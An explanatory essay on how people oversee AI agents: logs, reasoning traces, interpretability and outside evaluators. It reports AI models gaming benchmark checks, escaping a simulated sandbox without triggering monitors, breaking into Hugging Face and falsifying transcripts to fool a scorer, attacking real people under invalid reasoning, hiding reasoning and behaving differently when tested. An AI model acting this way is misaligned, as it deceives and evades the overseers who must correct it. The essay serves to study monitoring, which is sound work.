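As a general rule, Uesato and colleagues suggest training an AI system on its results when a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and on its steps otherwise. By this rule, a system that writes computer-checked proofs should learn from results, and one that gives medical advice should learn mostly from feedback on its steps. Steps also matter when a system answers factual questions, because people find it hard to rely on even a correct answer without seeing its sources.

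The rule does not cover cases where people can judge neither the results nor the steps. For example, a forecast of a vaccine policy's effects in thirty years might depend on assumptions that experts cannot assess. Developers could still use AI for the parts that people can check, such as finding trials and reading their methods, and leave the forecast to people who say how uncertain it is.

In 2022, Ought thought systems built from understandable steps were ahead, because most software used machine learning only for small jobs such as ranking search results. It hoped the most powerful systems would also be built mainly this way. Published accounts of reasoning models suggest this has not happened. However, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, rewarding results may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

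Today's systems divide long tasks into steps and write them down, much as Ought wanted, but they can learn to do so without anyone judging the individual steps. Ought was right that capable systems would game measures of results, as the audits of programming benchmarks found. It also expected this gaming to lead people to supervise steps in the most important uses. The *Kevin* researchers and the maintainers of those benchmarks repaired their checks on results instead. Such repairs depend on somebody noticing the cheating, often by reading what the system wrote while it worked.

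## Whether the record shows how the answer was reached

What an AI system writes while it works is evidence of its process only if the writing is true. The forged working papers at BF Borgers would have misled any inspector who trusted them.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its auditor really compared the forty prices with the deeds. The land registry has its own log of the deeds it handed out, which the auditor can't alter. The working papers are the auditor's own account. Nobody else can observe what the auditor thought while looking at each deed. The evidence about an AI agent is similar. Computer systems log its actions, the model writes out its reasoning, and researchers can partly read the activity inside the model. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell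 from such evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

### Logged actions

An agent asked whether anyone wrote a report on a computer failure could correctly answer no without looking in the folder where the company keeps such reports. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a program that tests for this. A person first approves a list of what the agent has to check and which evidence it may use. The program then compares the list with the log of the agent's searches and the documents it opened, without reading the model's reasoning. When the question is whether something is missing, the search counts for 70 per cent of the standard score and the answer for 30 per cent.

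The program also detects evidence that the agent should not have used. For example, an agent may be asked whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer might leave, find a report dated 12 March, and answer yes. The customer was at risk, but the employee could not have read a report that did not exist yet. In one of Flynt's cases, two leading language models acting as judges scored a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1, but the program gave it zero because the agent had never retrieved the document that the answer depended on.

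A log shows what an agent opened, but not what it did with the contents. An agent could open all forty deeds and then copy last year's prices. In an earlier study, scientific agents often collected evidence and then didn't use it. A log also shows little about why the agent acted. An agent that deletes a file may be tidying up or hiding a mistake.

AISI measured how much a monitor misses if it checks only actions. Models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* that Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Its undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI used its weakest simulated sandbox and a pre-release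 version of the model with the safeguards switched off, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Logs are also less trustworthy if the agent can edit them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a message board the agents had used. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

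### Testing written reasoning with hints

A reasoning trace can reveal a purpose that the log leaves out, such as deleting a file to hide a mistake. But it does so only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what led the model to its answer. Careful reading alone can't establish that, because a false account can be fluent and consistent.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested faithfulness by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time. One hint was that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another put the answer in data attached to the question. If the model chose C without the hint and A with it, the hint had probably changed its answer, and a faithful trace would mention the hint.

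Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent. More training on final answers made the traces more faithful at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set.

These rates are adjusted for answers that would have changed without the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 questions out of 100, and to each of the other answers on three. About three of the 30 switches probably happened by chance. If the model mentions the hint in nine of those 30 traces, the rate is 9/27, or 33 per cent, instead of 9/30.

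At a rate of 25 per cent, a trace that doesn't mention a hint tells the reader very little. Suppose half of a model's answers depend on a hint, and the model never mentions a hint it did not use. After reading a trace with no hint in it, the chance that the answer depended on one is:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375 / 0.875 ≈ 43%

The reader started at 50 per cent. A trace that mentions the hint is far more informative than one that doesn't, so a monitor should conclude little from finding no mention of it.

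The experiment may understate how much traces reveal about harder work. A model needs almost no thought to adopt a professor's answer, so it has little to write down. Cheating that takes twenty steps to plan is more likely to show up in the trace if the model can't plan it without writing.

### Thinking on paper

In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and research institutes, base their case for monitoring partly on models' need to write out long reasoning. For a long enough problem, a model uses its own text as working memory, as people use paper for long multiplication. A monitor can search that text for an intention to misbehave. It doesn't need a complete account of the model's reasoning, because one line about falsifying a result is reason enough to stop and investigate.

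They say this opportunity may not last. Monitoring misses some misbehaviour, so they recommend using it alongside other safety methods, and they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring. For example, rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can make the reasoning less informative.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in supports the case for monitoring. The company wrote that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in. That system was not running at the time, so this is the company's estimate, not a test result.

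In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the ability to oversee AI systems was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). AISI summarises the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

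One of those properties is a model's need to write out its working. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. Earlier models could solve problems that would take the student about six minutes, and GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. Both figures are estimates, but the change is large. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

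AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without being told to.

A project that would take a person several days still needs far more than 40 minutes of thought, so a monitor will usually have plenty to read. But the most important decision may be made quickly. An auditor can decide in a moment to copy last year's list, and the long working papers that follow may not mention it.

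A model's recorded reasoning can also be a poor explanation of its behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An investigator who read only the reasoning might conclude that the attack was an honest mistake about the test. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

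### Translating internal activity into text

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, whether or not it writes anything. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. If they succeed, they can look for reasoning that the model didn't write down.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two further copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a description in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the first copy has to put useful information into its description.

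When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Researchers checked these cases with other methods. The checks were warranted because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could come to use a phrase in a way that human readers would misunderstand, or the first copy could invent a detail that doesn't make the reconstruction less accurate.

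Even a correct description of a model's activations may not explain its answer. If an activation represents "this might be a test", that thought may or may not have changed what the model did next, and researchers need further evidence to find out. Similarly, an auditor's memory of seeing a deed does not prove that the deed determined the price in the report.

Lindsey writes that fully explaining how models work has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from that long-term aim to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision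 for Interpretability*. Henry quotes them as saying that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, conditions that fairly describe the Hugging Face incident. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activity in that case.

### Models that expect a test

Like the doctors Donabedian discussed, models may work differently if they think someone is watching. In 96 per cent of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A completely accurate record of such a test can still mislead people about how the model works when it doesn't expect to be tested.

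A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic tried to measure whether the same model acted on it by having an investigator with interpretability tools examine the transcripts of its own behavioural tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

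In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the published results don't show how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. This gap is serious because test results will be too favourable if a model becomes more careful when it suspects a test, but may still be a good guide to its ordinary work if it merely adds a note saying so. Researchers could find out which happens by suppressing the suspicion, or by making the test more realistic, and comparing the results.

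### People also misreport their reasons

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard of self-knowledge that people don't meet. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested that it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

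As in the hint experiment, the researchers knew of something that influenced the choice and looked for it in the explanation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments and give reasons that seem plausible. That could be one reason why having to justify estimates improved accuracy so little in the experiments with imaginary bugs.

People still hold one another to account, partly by relying on other evidence. A client doesn't need a perfect description of the auditor's thoughts if the registry's log shows forty requests for deeds and the working papers record a discrepancy that only someone who had read the deeds could have found.

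Nisbett and Wilson could not rerun a shopper's choice with the stockings in a different order, but researchers can run a model on the same question hundreds of times and change one detail. This lets them test an explanation directly, provided they have access to the model. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either.

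### What outside assessors may see and publish

AI companies hold most of the evidence about how their models work, so outsiders depend on the access the companies give them. Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a model alone also won't reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

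In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require it to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified,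 without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

An assessor may be free to publish its conclusions but not the reasons for them. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader scope than the categories in the October announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

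That may be a good reason, but it means readers can't check the redacted evidence. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about which is best, much as an investor who reads an audit opinion has to trust the auditor without seeing the working papers.

A company may also withhold less than its formal rights allow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had much less to reveal. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but it also gives the company more reason to keep that evidence private.

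OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. They will also study whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests pick up deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

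OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. An agreed scope is a limitation, because an assessor allowed to examine only certain tests is unlikely to discover a problem that nobody thought to include. Still, six weeks spent on a well-defined question may produce clearer findings than open-ended access would.

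Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Similarly, if a company keeps its financial auditors from examining some of its records, they can qualify their opinion and say why.
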